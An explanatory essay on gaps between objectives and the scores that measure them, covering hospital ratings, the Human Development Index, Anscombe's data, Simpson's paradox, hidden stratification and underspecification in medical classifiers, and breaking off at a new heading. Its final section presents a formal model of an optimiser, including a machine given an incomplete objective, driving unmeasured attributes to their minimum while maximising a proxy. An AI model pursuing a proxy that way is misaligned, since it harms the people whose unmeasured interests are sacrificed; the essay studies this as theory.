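# Dimension gaps between objectives and their measurements

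## What is a dimension gap?

A dimension gap is the difference between the attributes that make something valuable and the attributes that a reader can distinguish using only its score. In *Against Proxy Optimization*, the philosopher Sven Neth gives examples of simple numbers that stand in for complex values, such as test scores for education, step counts for health, and gross domestic product for welfare. Psychologists, decision analysts, economists and computer scientists have each studied part of the problem, mostly under different names.

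### The terms

The *objective* is what somebody actually wants, described by all the attributes that bear on its value. An *attribute* is one respect in which a state of affairs can be better or worse. Many papers call it a "dimension" or "feature" instead. Decision analysts use "objective" differently. In *Generating Objectives*, Bond, Carlson and Keeney (2008) call each separate desire an objective, so a summer vacation might have three: seeing a new part of the country, pursuing outdoor activities and controlling costs. In the terms used here, these are three attributes of one objective, a good vacation.

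A *measure* is a procedure, such as counting deaths within thirty days of an operation, that assigns a value to one attribute or a mixture of several. Decision analysts, however, often call the measure itself an attribute. *Selecting Attributes to Measure the Achievement of Objectives* uses the word this way in its criteria for a good attribute, which should be unambiguous, comprehensive, direct, operational and understandable.

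A *score* is the number, or few numbers, that people report and use to judge or choose. It becomes a *proxy* when someone pursues it in place of the objective. *Preferences for Proxy Attributes* (1987) uses the term more loosely, calling any indirect measure of an ultimate objective a proxy attribute, whether or not anyone pursues that measure.

### Three hospitals

Suppose a health ministry rates hospitals from 0 to 10 on survival, infection control, waiting time and dignity (how respectfully staff treat patients). Ten is always best, so a 10 for waiting time means short waits. The ministry publishes one score for each hospital, the mean of its survival and infection control ratings.

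| Hospital | Survival | Infection control | Waiting time | Dignity | Published score | Mean of all four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| B | 10 | 2 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| C | 6 | 6 | 1 | 1 | 6 | 3.5 |

All three hospitals have a published score of 6, but they differ greatly. Hospital C keeps patients waiting and treats them badly, but neither fact affects its score. This is *omission*, where the measurement leaves out an attribute of the objective. The ministry did measure Hospital B's poor infection control, but it averaged that score of 2 with a 10 for survival. Combining several measured attributes into fewer numbers like this is *aggregation*. B's high survival score makes up for its low infection control score, which is called *compensation*.

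The two faults need different repairs. If the ministry averages all four ratings, it fixes the omission but not the aggregation. C drops to 3.5, which shows that something is wrong there, but B stays at 6. If the ministry instead prints survival and infection control side by side, readers can see B's 10 and 2, but C still looks exactly like A.

Aggregation is not always a loss. Neth's model, like many others, treats the objective as a function that gives every state of the world one number, with the right trade-offs between attributes built in. If a point of survival is worth a point of infection control, A and B are equally good and their shared score of 6 is accurate. But if survival matters three times as much, the weighted mean is 8 for B and 6 for A. If the weights are reversed, as a patient with a weak immune system might prefer, B gets 4. Publishing only the 6 imposes equal weights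 on every reader. Even when those weights are right, a 6 doesn't show a hospital manager what to fix.

### Counting the invisible directions

Linear algebra shows how much information a score like this must lose. Each hospital's *n* = 4 ratings form a list, *x* = (survival, infection control, waiting time, dignity). The published score multiplies these ratings by the weights (½, ½, 0, 0) and adds the results. More generally, a ministry might publish *k* such weighted sums, which means multiplying *x* by a matrix *W* with *k* rows and *n* columns.

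Two hospitals *x* and *y* get identical scores exactly when *W*(*x* − *y*) = 0. The differences that satisfy this equation form the null space of *W*, whose dimension is *n* minus the rank of *W*. The rank is the number of linearly independent rows, so it cannot exceed *k*. Therefore, **a linear score that maps *n* attributes to *k* numbers has at least *n* − *k* independent directions of change that do not affect the score.** There are more than *n* − *k* when some of the published numbers are redundant, as they would be if a ministry printed both the mean and the sum of the same two ratings.

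For the hospital score, 4 − 1 = 3, and three such directions are:

- (1, −1, 0, 0): survival gains a point and infection control loses one;
- (0, 0, 1, 0): waiting time changes and nothing else does;
- (0, 0, 0, 1): dignity changes and nothing else does.

Hospital B is hospital A moved four steps along the first direction, and hospital C is A moved five steps backwards along each of the other two. Combining these moves doesn't change the published score either, so a hospital rated (10, 2, 1, 1), with B's infections and C's wards, would also publish a 6.

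The mean of all four ratings is still one number, so it too has three invisible directions. Only publishing more separate numbers would reduce that count. One direction is still (1, −1, 0, 0), the exchange that hides hospital B. The other two, (0, 1, −1, 0) and (0, 0, 1, −1), are new and are also exchanges between attributes. The score now changes whenever a single rating falls by itself, which is an improvement. But it misses some changes that the old score showed. A hospital that goes from (6, 6, 6, 6) to (10, 10, 2, 2) would rise from 6 to 10 on the old score and stay at 6 on the new one.

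The count treats all directions alike, however much each one matters, and it applies strictly only to weighted sums. For a smooth but curved formula, the same count holds for small changes around any one hospital, though the invisible directions may differ between hospitals.

### How the gap differs from error

A hospital's survival rating also depends partly on luck. A few unexpected deaths will change the rating of a hospital with 200 patients but barely affect that of one with 20,000. This random error shrinks as data accumulate, but the dimension gap does not. Even if the ministry followed every patient for a decade, dignity would still have a weight of zero in the rating.

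When people select on a score that contains error, the winners tend to be less good than they look, even if the objective has only one attribute. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) explains this with a model in which the metric equals the goal plus normally distributed noise. Picking the highest values of the metric selects partly for a high goal value and partly for lucky noise. Manheim and Garrabrant regard this as unavoidable with any inexact metric.

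Noise and a dimension gap can be hard to tell apart in a single table of data. Manheim and Garrabrant point out that when a metric ignores one of the causes of a goal, that cause can behave just like extra noise. Repeating the measurement usually helps, because next year's luck will be different, while hospital C will probably still have long queues.

Psychologists have a more developed vocabulary for systematic faults, because they have long had to defend what their tests measure. Their word for the concept behind a test, such as mathematical knowledge, is a *construct*, and *construct validity* is the degree to which a measure captures the concept that people say it measures, a question that also arises for AI benchmarks. Messick, in *Validity of Psychological Assessment* (1995), names two main threats to it:

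- **Construct underrepresentation.** The assessment is too narrow and leaves out important dimensions of the construct. This is omission.
- **Construct-irrelevant variance.** The assessment is too broad, and scores vary for reasons that have nothing to do with the construct. A history test full of difficult prose marks down poor readers who know their history. A reading test built on a passage that some pupils already know gives those pupils marks they have not earned.

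Messick describes the second fault as excess *reliable* variance. It is reliable because the poor reader loses marks on every sitting, so averaging over many sittings does not remove the effect. Similarly, a hospital survival rating that is not adjusted for how ill patients were on arrival penalises the hospital that accepts the hardest cases.

Messick thought both threats were at work in all assessments. Fixing the first can make the second worse. If the ministry adds dignity to the score through a long written questionnaire, the score will cover something it had left out, but it will also partly reflect how comfortable each hospital's patients are with such questionnaires. Aggregation does not fit neatly under either heading, because a test can cover every part of its construct, measure nothing else, and still add the parts into one mark.

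### Three kinds of proxy

Neth sorts proxies by how they depart from the true value.

A *subset proxy* depends on fewer attributes than the objective does. His example is step count as a proxy for health. Health depends on many factors, and step count is one that is easy to measure.

A proxy can also keep all the attributes but use a *simpler formula*. If the true value is α*x* + β*y* and nobody knows the weights α and β, people may use *x* + *y* instead. The ranking can still be wrong, as it was for hospitals A and B once survival counted triple.

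Finally, a *correlated proxy* may share no attributes with the objective. A ministry might judge hospitals by how many nurses resign each year. Patients do not value low turnover for its own sake, but wards that keep their nurses may well provide better care. Such a proxy is informative only while the correlation lasts.

Real scores often mix these types. The hospital score drops two attributes and also weights the remaining two equally. Neth concentrates on subset proxies because people so often use a proxy when measuring everything is difficult, and he is mainly interested in when maximising such a proxy makes things worse. He also grants that proxies are useful, because they let people make decisions when the true value is too complicated to measure.

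### Why a few numbers are often enough

Single scores are useful despite their invisible directions, because attributes tend to move together. Suppose good management improves survival, infection control, waiting time and dignity in equal steps, so that every hospital in the country lies somewhere on the line (*t*, *t*, *t*, *t*). One number then locates a hospital exactly. The three invisible directions still exist mathematically, but no hospital has ever moved along them. Hospital A lies on this line, but B and C do not, which is why the score fails for them.

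Causal knowledge can justify short lists in a similar way. In *A Framework for Designing Reward Functions*, Shi and Knox (2026) want the formulas that score a learning program's performance to have few terms. They diagram which outcomes cause which others. An outcome counts as covered if the designer measures it directly, or if it has causes in the diagram and all its immediate causes are covered. An algorithm then finds the cheapest set of measurements that covers everything of interest. If dignity depends on staffing and on how senior nurses speak to patients, measuring staffing alone will not cover it. Shi and Knox assume that somebody can work out the causal relationships, which for a hospital would be a research programme in itself.

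The number of attributes also depends on how people describe the objective. Shi and Knox ask why each item on an initial list matters. For a driving task, "avoid traffic" and "avoid construction" both matter because they save time, so they become one item. "Drive safely" and "drive smoothly" remain separate because the first reduces collisions and the second reduces passenger discomfort. Whether an attribute belongs at all can also depend on the description. In Messick's example, skill in communicating mathematical ideas might well be irrelevant to a test of mathematical knowledge, but it belongs to the broader construct that American mathematics teachers called "mathematical power".

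*n* depends on how we list the attributes. If we split survival into survival after surgery, after stroke and after childbirth, the hospital example has six attributes and five invisible directions, although no hospital has changed. Ranking scores by *n* − *k* is therefore a mistake when their lists differ. Shortening a list is harmless when the merged items are routes to the same end, as with traffic and construction. But merging survival and infection control into "clinical quality" only moves the aggregation from the score to the description, where it is harder to notice.

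### Goodhart's law

Correlations that make a short score useful may not hold once people try to raise the score. This is an instance of Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure tends to become less informative once someone makes it a target.

Goodhart's law comes from monetary policy. In the early 1970s central banks began to guide policy by the quantity of money in the hope of controlling inflation, and each country tended to choose the monetary aggregate that had tracked national income most steadily. By 1975 many of these relationships had broken down, and the breakdowns seemed worst for the aggregates the banks had chosen. At a conference in Sydney that year, the British economist Charles Goodhart remarked that a statistical pattern tends to break down once the authorities put pressure on it "for control purposes". In *Goodhart's law* (2018), a first-person account published online,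 he calls this a humorous, throwaway line based on limited empirical observation. The version most people now quote comes from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern, in *'Improving ratings'* (1997), a paper on audit in British universities: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

Strathern's wording is stronger than the evidence warrants. John, Caldwell and colleagues (2024), in *Dead rats, dopamine, performance metrics, and peacock tails*, reviewed cases from government, biology and machine learning, and stress that the proxy often diverges only partly from the goal. The law also concerns what happens under pressure, whereas a dimension gap can exist without it, since Hospital C would publish its 6 even if nobody there had heard of the score.

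## Which failures can an unchanged score conceal?

A score that matches last year's, or a competitor's, can conceal important differences in at least five ways. A high value can offset a low one, data with very different patterns can share the same statistics, an overall comparison can reverse within groups, an average can hide a group that does badly, and a test can leave out the conditions in which failures occur.

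### Compensation

In the hospital example, B got a 6 because the ministry averaged B's 10 for survival with its 2 for infection control. Other formulas let a high score compensate less for a low one.

| Hospital | Survival | Infection control | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| B | 10 | 2 | 6 | 4.47 | 2 |

The geometric mean of two ratings is the square root of their product, here √(10 × 2) ≈ 4.47. da Silva Vieira, Biggeri and colleagues (2026), in *A Comparative Review of Methods to Create a Composite Index*, place the arithmetic and geometric means in one family of formulas. With equal weights, it is

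*M* = ((*x*₁^*p* + … + *x*ₙ^*p*) / *n*)^(1/*p*).

Setting *p* = 1 gives the arithmetic mean, letting *p* approach 0 gives the geometric mean, and letting it fall towards minus infinity gives the minimum. The lower *p* is, the less a high rating can make up for a low one.

Lowering *p* changes which hospitals tie but never eliminates ties. A hospital rated 5 and 4 has the same geometric mean as B, although both its ratings are higher than B's 2. Under the minimum, B ties with a hospital rated 2 and 2, so its excellent survival doesn't raise its score. da Silva Vieira and colleagues compared 13 ways of building an index of national wellbeing against nine conditions, such as penalties for imbalance and minimum thresholds for human needs. No method met all nine, and the choice of method significantly changed how countries ranked.

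The Human Development Index (HDI), which the United Nations Development Programme (UNDP) introduced in 1990, combines life expectancy, education and income per head, and there has been a dispute about how to combine them. UNDP first converts each to a number between 0 and 1 using a fixed minimum and maximum. In the 2010 edition, a life expectancy of 20 years counted as 0 and one of 83.2 years as 1. UNDP uses the logarithm of income, so a doubling counts equally at $1,000 and at $10,000. Before 2010 the HDI was the arithmetic mean of the three numbers. Since then it has been their geometric mean, the cube root of their product.

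Klugman and Kovacevic (2011), writing from inside UNDP, explained the change to a geometric mean in *Measuring Wellbeing*. The old formula gave health the same priority however bad a country's health was. They thought people could make up for some deficits, but also needed a basic level of each capability to benefit from the others, since schooling, for example, is of little use to someone who is starving. The geometric mean also has a technical advantage, because multiplying one component by a constant leaves the country rankings unchanged.

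For many countries, the switch from an arithmetic to a geometric mean makes little difference. UNDP's *Human Development Report 2025 technical notes* (2025) use the example of Benin, which scores 0.628 for health, 0.396 for education and 0.550 for income. The geometric mean of these scores is 0.515, and the arithmetic mean would have been 0.525. UNDP now uses an arithmetic mean within the education component, so Benin's 0.578 for children's expected schooling offsets its 0.213 for adults' past schooling.

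In countries close to one of the minimum values, an unchanged HDI can conceal a large loss. The economist Martin Ravallion, then director of the World Bank's research group, calculated how much extra annual income per head would keep the HDI unchanged if life expectancy fell by a year. It was $0.51 in Zimbabwe and about $9,000 in the richest countries (Ravallion 2011, *Valuing longevity in the Human Development Index*). A policy that shortened Zimbabwean lives by a year on average and raised annual incomes by 52 cents would have counted as progress in human development.

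The formula shows where these numbers come from. Write *L* for life expectancy and *Y* for income. The 2010 income minimum was $163. A small rise in *L* raises the HDI in proportion to 1/(*L* − 20), and a small rise in *Y* raises it in proportion to 1/(*Y* ln(*Y*/163)). Dividing one by the other gives

income equivalent of one year = *Y* ln(*Y*/163) / (*L* − 20).

Zimbabwe's life expectancy was 47, and Ravallion's value of 51 cents for an extra year of life implies an income of about $176. This is close to the index's minimum of $163, so the logarithm of their ratio is only about 0.08. In a country with an income of $80,000 per head and a life expectancy of 76, an extra year is valued at about $8,850. If UNDP had kept the arithmetic mean and used the same minimum and maximum values, an extra year would have been worth about 10% of income in every country, or about $18 in Zimbabwe. Ravallion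 found that the geometric mean reduced the value of an extra year in all but eight of 169 countries.

Ravallion also calculated what Zimbabwe, with an HDI of 0.14, would need to catch up with the next lowest country, the Democratic Republic of the Congo, at 0.24. In *How can Zimbabwe avoid having the world's worst Human Development Index?*, he found that it would need a life expectancy of 154 years if only health improved, 41 years of schooling if only education improved, or an income of $240 a year if only income rose.

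In *What the new HDI tells us about Africa*, Francisco Rodríguez, head of research at UNDP's Human Development Report Office, rejected this reading of the trade-offs. He argued that the HDI is an index of capabilities, meaning people's opportunities to lead lives they have reason to choose, and not a measure of welfare. On this view, the $9,000 reflects how little extra income adds to the capabilities of people who are already rich, not the price of a year of life. He also thought critics had exaggerated the effect on Africa, whose average HDI was 62.3% of the world's under the new formula and would have been 64.1% under the old one.

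Ravallion (2010), in *Human Development Index Debate Round 2*, replied that UNDP could not dismiss trade-offs as irrelevant while changing the formula to fix them. He agreed that the old formula had allowed too much compensation between dimensions, but preferred an alternative devised by the economist Satya Chakravarty.

UNDP's formula does what its designers wanted when health declines within one country. At an income of $1,000, if life expectancy falls from 60 to 40, the income equivalent of another year doubles from about $45 to $91. Rodríguez's argument also makes sense of the high figures in rich countries. It is much less convincing for Zimbabwe, where the 51-cent figure depends heavily on where UNDP happened to set the minimum income. UNDP has since lowered that minimum to $100, which would make a year worth about $3.70 using Zimbabwe's other 2010 figures and ignoring the change in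 the price base.

Later scholars did not settle the matter. Anand (2018), in *Recasting Human Development Measures*, called Ravallion's criticism compelling. *The 'Troubling Tradeoffs' Paradox and a Resolution* found that Chakravarty's indices have more sensible trade-offs but the HDI produces more sensible rankings. Under either mean, modest economic growth can keep a poor country's HDI rising while its health system collapses, which is the kind of concealment that worried Ravallion.

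### Shape

A summary can also fail when all its numbers are correct and nobody has mixed different attributes. In 1973 the statistician Francis Anscombe published four small data sets to show why analysts should plot their data. Each has 11 pairs of *x* and *y* values, and according to University of Toronto's *The Anscombe Data*, three of the sets use the same *x* values.

In all four sets, the mean of *x* is 9 and the mean of *y* is about 7.5. The correlation is about 0.82 and the best-fitting line is *y* = 3 + 0.5*x*, as Franke shows in *Motivating example*, a chapter of an online textbook. The software company GraphPad lists other matching results, including the standard errors, the confidence intervals for the slope and intercept, and the P value for whether the slope is zero. Someone who saw only a standard regression report would have no reason to think the sets differed.

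But the sets differ a great deal, which matters when someone uses the line. At *x* = 20, the line predicts a *y* of 13 for every set. The last column below gives the value found by continuing the pattern visible in a plot of each set.

| Set | What a plot shows | Value at *x* = 20 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Points scattered loosely around a straight line | About 13 |
| 2 | A smooth curve that peaks near *x* = 11 and then falls | About −1 |
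| 3 | Ten points almost exactly on a shallower line, and one far above it | About 11 |
| 4 | Ten points at *x* = 8 and one at *x* = 19 | No pattern to continue |

In the fourth set, the slope depends entirely on one point, because the other points all have the same *x* value and don't determine a slope.

Anscombe's sets don't quite show that charts beat statistics, though people often cite them for that. GraphPad points out that some numerical checks distinguish the sets, such as a runs test, which looks for long streaks of points on the same side of the fitted line. The usual statistics miss the problem because they measure other things.

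Anscombe did not explain how he made his sets, but others have since automated the process. The best-known examples began with the "Datasaurus", a dinosaur-shaped scatter plot that the visualisation expert Alberto Cairo drew as a joke. According to OpenIntro's *Summary Statistics and the Datasaurus Dozen*, it has 142 points, and its summary statistics could easily suggest a shapeless cloud. In *Same Stats, Different Graphs*, Matejka and Fitzmaurice (2017) then built 12 more sets that have nearly the same statistics but form other patterns.

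The method is simulated annealing. The algorithm starts with an existing data set and a target shape, such as a circle or a star, and moves one point slightly at random. If the move would change any of the chosen statistics at the second decimal place, the algorithm discards it. Otherwise, it keeps the move if the point is now closer to the target shape. Early in the run, it also keeps some moves that take a point farther from the shape, so that points do not get stuck, and it keeps fewer of these as the run goes on. The points form the target shape after many thousands of moves.

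In one collection that Matejka and Fitzmaurice made this way, every set has a mean *x* of 54.02 and a mean *y* of 48.09, standard deviations of 14.52 and 24.79, and a correlation of 0.32. Van Wageningen, Telea and Mchedlidze (2026), in a paper also called *Same Stats, Different Graphs*, trace the idea of using a search algorithm for this to earlier work by Chatterjee and Firat. They used a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly combines and alters its best candidates.

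The search has so much freedom because the points can move in many independent directions without changing the summary statistics. A set of 142 points has 284 coordinates. Holding two means, two standard deviations and a correlation fixed removes five directions of small change, which leaves 279. Rounding the statistics to two decimals allows slightly more movement.

Because these data sets were constructed, they show what can happen but not how often it does. Real measurements will hardly ever form the shape of a dinosaur, but curves, outliers and results that depend on a single extreme case are much more common.

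### Reversal between groups

Combining results from different groups can make the worse of two options look like the better one. The standard medical example is *Comparison of treatment of renal calculi* (Charig, Webb and colleagues, 1986), which compared several treatments for kidney stones, including open surgery and percutaneous nephrolithotomy (removing the stone through a small puncture). A treatment counted as successful if, after three months, the stone was gone or what remained was smaller than 2 mm.

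In a study of kidney stone treatments, percutaneous treatment succeeded in 83% of patients and open surgery in 78%. Julious and Mullee (1994) later used the study in *Confounding and Simpson's paradox* to show that this comparison is misleading, because open surgery does better in both groups when the patients are split by stone size.

| Stones | Open surgery | Percutaneous treatment |
|---|---|---|
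| Smaller than 2 cm | 81 of 87 (93%) | 234 of 270 (87%) |
| 2 cm or larger | 192 of 263 (73%) | 55 of 80 (69%) |
| All patients | 273 of 350 (78%) | 289 of 350 (83%) |

This is Simpson's paradox, in which combining groups reverses a comparison. It happens here because large stones are harder to treat, and 75% of the open surgery patients had them, compared with 23% of the percutaneous patients. Each overall rate is an average of the two rates above it, weighted by how many patients of each type the treatment received, so the 78% for open surgery reflects mostly hard cases and the 83% for percutaneous treatment reflects mostly easy ones.

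We can remove this imbalance by giving both treatments the same mix of stone sizes. Of the 700 patients, 51% had small stones and 49% had large ones. With those weights, open surgery would succeed in 0.51 × 93.1% + 0.49 × 73.0% ≈ 83% of cases and percutaneous treatment in about 78%, almost exactly the reverse of their unadjusted rates.

The table does not prove that open surgery was the better treatment. The gaps within the groups are 6 and 4 percentage points, and neither is statistically significant. Doctors also did not assign patients to treatments at random, so the two sets of patients may have differed in other ways that affected success. The success rate also leaves out pain, cost and time in hospital, where a small puncture has obvious advantages over open surgery. The same study reported 92% success for a third method, which breaks stones with shock waves from outside the body. A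 reader would want to know how large those stones were before comparing that figure with the others.

Splitting the data can also mislead. Stone size was there before treatment and affects the result, so a fair comparison has to take it into account. But if someone had instead split the patients by whether they bled after the operation, comparing treatments within each group would hide part of the treatment's effect, because treatment can cause bleeding. The numbers can look identical in both situations, so choosing between the combined table and the split one requires knowing which events cause which.

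### Subgroups

An average can also mislead when there is only one option and nothing to reverse. If a group makes up a share *q* of cases and does *d* points worse than everyone else, it lowers the overall score by *q* × *d*. A group that makes up 1 in 20 cases and does 20 points worse lowers the average by one point, which many readers would attribute to noise.

Medical imaging researchers encountered this problem in the late 2010s, when image classifiers were first reported to be nearly as accurate as radiologists. Oakden-Rayner, Dunnmon and colleagues (2019) named it hidden stratification in *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*. Developers train and test a classifier with labels that are usually coarser than the diseases. The label "lung cancer", for example, covers solid and subsolid tumours, in the centre of the lung or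 near its edge. These tumours look different on a scan and have different consequences for patients, but a developer who has only that label can calculate only one accuracy figure for all of them.

The researchers measured the effect in three ways. They added the missing labels to a test set by hand, examined a classifier's errors for patterns, and had an algorithm group similar images. They found performance differences of up to 20% on clinically important subsets.

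One of their chest X-ray cases involved pneumothorax, a collapsed lung. Doctors treat it by inserting a chest drain, a tube that is visible on later X-rays. A classifier can then get many cases right by detecting the drain, but patients with drains have already been diagnosed. The overall score can hide this reliance on drains. Suppose a test set has 1,000 X-rays of collapsed lungs, 800 with a drain and 200 without.

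| Classifier | Found with drain (of 800) | Found without drain (of 200) | Found overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | 760 (95%) | 120 (60%) | 880 (88%) |
| Q | 704 (88%) | 176 (88%) | 880 (88%) |

Classifiers P and Q both find 88% of the collapsed lungs. In an emergency department, where patients have not yet been treated, P would miss 40% of collapsed lungs and Q would miss 12%.

The lack of labels was still the main obstacle for researchers working on the problem in 2026. *Beyond Metadata* (2026) describes failures that cluster by equipment, anatomy or demographic group, and notes that hospital records often don't match the groups that matter clinically. Some training methods improve results for the worst-off group, but they generally need someone to specify the groups. *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (2026) makes a similar point about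 the usual audit, which compares accuracy across recorded attributes such as age and sex. The audit will miss a failure caused by how a machine produced the image if nobody recorded that information. Some researchers have turned to algorithms that search for failing groups automatically.

The HDI has the same weakness at the level of countries. Alkire and Foster pointed out that any two countries with the same average achievements get the same traditional HDI, however unequally those achievements are spread. UNDP now also publishes a version that adjusts for inequality. For each component, it calculates

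*A* = 1 − (geometric mean of people's values / arithmetic mean of people's values)

and multiplies the component by 1 − *A*. If everybody has the same value, the two means are equal and there is no reduction. For two people with incomes of 10 and 2, *A* is 1 − 4.47/6 ≈ 0.25, so the pair would lose about a quarter. UNDP gives the example of Nepal, whose 2023 HDI falls from 0.622 to 0.437 after the adjustment, a loss of 29.7%.

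Even the adjusted figure cannot show whether the same people are badly off in every respect. In one country, half the population might have poor health and the other half poor schooling, while in another, one half has both problems and the other half has neither. Health and schooling are each as unequal in the first country as in the second, so the adjusted index is the same for both. UNDP acknowledges this limitation. Fixing it would require all the data on each person to come from a single survey, which many countries do not have.

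### Untested conditions

In the pneumothorax example, an evaluator could have exposed classifier P's failure by counting the patients without drains separately. That would have been impossible if every collapsed lung in the test set had had a drain.

A simple classifier illustrates this. Let *x*₁ be 1 if the X-ray shows signs of a collapsed lung and 0 if not, and let *x*₂ be 1 if it shows a drain and 0 if not. The classifier calculates *w* *x*₁ + (1 − *w*) *x*₂, where *w* is a number between 0 and 1 learned in training, and reports a collapsed lung if the result is above 0.5. Suppose that *x*₁ and *x*₂ always agree in the training and test data. Then the result is 1 for every collapsed lung and 0 for every healthy one, so every value of *w* gives a perfect test score, however much test data of this kind is added. But for an untreated patient with a collapsed lung, *x*₁ = 1 and *x*₂ = 0, so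 the result is *w*. A classifier with *w* = 0.9 finds every such case, while one with *w* = 0.1 finds none.

D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) named this problem in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*. A training procedure is underspecified if it can produce many models that do equally well on held-out test data but differ in ways that matter elsewhere. Developers had long known that models often do worse in new settings. They added that models from the same procedure, with the same test score, can do worse by very different amounts. Which model a developer gets may depend on something as arbitrary as the random numbers used to start training.

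The team illustrated the idea with a standard model of an epidemic. Let β be the number of people whom each infectious person infects per day at the start, and *D* the number of days for which a person stays infectious. Early on, cases grow exponentially at a rate of β − 1/*D*. Data from the first weeks can therefore pin down this difference, but not β and *D* separately. Take two versions that both grow by 0.1 a day:

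| | β | *D* | People each case infects (β*D*) | Share of population infectious at the peak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short infections | 0.30 | 5 days | 1.5 | 6% |
| Long infections | 0.15 | 20 days | 3 | 30% |

The last column follows from the model's formula for the peak, 1 − (1 + ln *R*)/*R*, with *R* = β*D*. Both versions fit the early case counts equally well, so telling them apart requires measuring how long people stay infectious. A health service that prepared for the smaller peak would have a fifth of the beds it needed if the larger one occurred.

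D'Amour and colleagues then looked for the same pattern in working systems. They trained image classifiers repeatedly, changing only the random starting values. The classifiers had nearly equal accuracy on the ordinary test images, but their accuracy varied much more on blurred or otherwise distorted images. The researchers reported similar results for medical images, language, health records and genetics. For example, models that detect eye disease caused by diabetes had similar scores on the standard test but differed more on photographs from a type of camera missing from the training data.

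A test score is still useful, since a model that fails the ordinary test will seldom be a good choice. Two models with equal scores may also behave alike everywhere that matters, but the scores alone are no reason to assume so. Developers can test for particular differences, as the team did with distorted images, only if they think of them first.

Another safeguard is to monitor systems in use and raise an alarm when an input looks unlike the training data, which works best when the input is obviously strange. *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* reports that such methods have difficulty detecting subtle differences in how a machine acquires an image, which can reduce accuracy without setting off the alarm. If a hospital replaces its scanner, diagnoses may get worse even though the new images look normal to staff and don't trigger the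 alarm.

### Omission, aggregation or both

Compensation and shape are failures of aggregation, in which the score loses information that was measured. The ministry had B's rating of 2 for infection control, and anyone with Anscombe's data can plot the points. Untested conditions are a failure of omission, because nobody has measured what happens in them.

Reversals and weak subgroups can come from either omission or aggregation. Charig and colleagues had recorded stone size, so the misleading 78% and 83% resulted from aggregation alone. If they had not recorded it, omission would have contributed too, and readers could not have corrected the percentages. Hidden stratification usually involves both, since the labels leave out the type of case and the accuracy figure averages over all the types. Better labels will not help much if developers still publish only the average.

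The distinction affects whether a repair requires new data. Julious and Mullee explained the kidney-stone reversal eight years after the original study without new patients. But to find out how a classifier performs on a new scanner, a hospital has to collect images from that scanner and have doctors diagnose them.

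## When does maximising a score damage what it leaves out?

A score can hide a failure even when nobody is trying to raise the score. Trying to raise it can also cause a failure, by taking money, time or attention away from attributes that the score does not record. This is *proxy failure*, in which the objective gets worse because someone is raising the proxy. The main theoretical results concern attributes that compete for the same limited resources. In that case, optimising the score hard enough reduces every unmeasured attribute as far as possible. Whether people end up worse off depends on how far those attributes can fall and how much they matter.

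### A model with limited resources

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, modelled a person who gives a machine an incomplete description of what they want. As Neth points out, the same model fits a school that pursues test scores. It has five parts:

- A *state* lists the level of each of *L* attributes.
- The *true value* of a state goes up whenever one attribute goes up and the others stay the same.
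- The *cost* of a state also goes up with every attribute, and a state is feasible only if its cost is within a fixed budget.
- Each attribute has a *lower bound*, below which it cannot fall.
- The *proxy* goes up with each of *J* attributes, where *J* is less than *L*, and does not depend on the others.

The optimiser starts from an initial state and changes it gradually, by any route that stays within the budget, until the proxy is as high as it can be. If the proxy has no maximum, it keeps rising without limit. The model contains no uncertainty or measurement error, so any harm in it comes from the dimension gap.

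The assumption about cost is important because it implies that a hospital can always free resources for improving survival by treating patients with less dignity. This would be false if respectful treatment required no resources or helped patients recover.

### Why unmeasured attributes fall to their minimum

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's first theorem is that if the optimisation settles on a final state, every unmeasured attribute is at its lower bound there.

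The proof is by contradiction. Suppose a hospital has reached the final state and dignity is still above its minimum. If the hospital lowers dignity slightly, the proxy stays the same, because it doesn't depend on dignity, but the cost falls. The cost function has no sudden jumps, so the hospital can use the saving to raise survival slightly and stay within its budget. This raises the proxy. But the proxy was already at its maximum in the final state, so dignity cannot have been above its minimum.

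Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell call this result unsurprising and note that the final state may not be bad. Neth gives an example with two attributes, *x* and *y*. The true value is *x* + 2*y*, the proxy is *y*, and the constraint is *x* + *y* ≤ 5. If *x* cannot fall below 0, maximising *y* leads to *x* = 0 and *y* = 5. The true value is then 10, the highest possible, because a unit of *y* adds twice as much value as a unit of *x* and counts equally towards the limit of 5.

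Neth also notices that the proof never uses the assumption that true value rises with every attribute, so it also covers proxies that are only correlated with true value. A ministry that cares only about quality of care but maximises nurse retention will drive quality to its minimum if the two compete for the same budget. This would explain why a correlation that looked reliable can disappear once the proxy is optimised.

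### An example in numbers

Neth's main example has two attributes, *x* and *y*, which might be happiness and beauty. The true value is *x* + *y*, neither attribute can fall below 0, and the budget is

2^*x* + 2^*y* ≤ 20.

Each extra unit of an attribute uses twice as much of the budget as the one before, so an even split is best. Then 2^*x* = 10, which gives *x* = *y* ≈ 3.32 and a value of about 6.64.

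Suppose beauty is hard to measure and someone maximises *x* alone. By the theorem, *y* ends at 0. That uses 1 unit of the budget, since 2^0 = 1, and leaves 19 for *x*. So 2^*x* = 19, which gives *x* ≈ 4.25, and the value is also about 4.25.

Whether this is a loss depends on the starting point. Someone who began at (3, 3), with a value of 6, has lost 1.75. Someone who began at (2, 2), with a value of 4, has gained 0.25 but could have gained 2.64.

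The table follows the optimisation from (3, 3), assuming that the optimiser keeps *y* as high as it can at each step.

| *x* | *y* | Budget used | True value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 16 | 6 |
| 3.58 | 3 | 20 | 6.58 |
| 4 | 2 | 20 | 6 |
| 4.17 | 1 | 20 | 5.17 |
| 4.25 | 0 | 20 | 4.25 |
| 4.32 | −5 | 20 | −0.68 |

At the start there is unused budget, so *x* can rise without lowering *y*, and the true value rises too. Once the budget runs out, *x* can rise only if *y* falls, and each further unit of *y* given up adds less to *x* (0.42, then 0.17, then 0.08).

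The last row applies only if the lower bound on *y* is −5 instead of 0. The optimiser then lowers *y* by five more units to raise *x* by another 0.07, and the true value falls to about −0.68.

### When the loss has no limit

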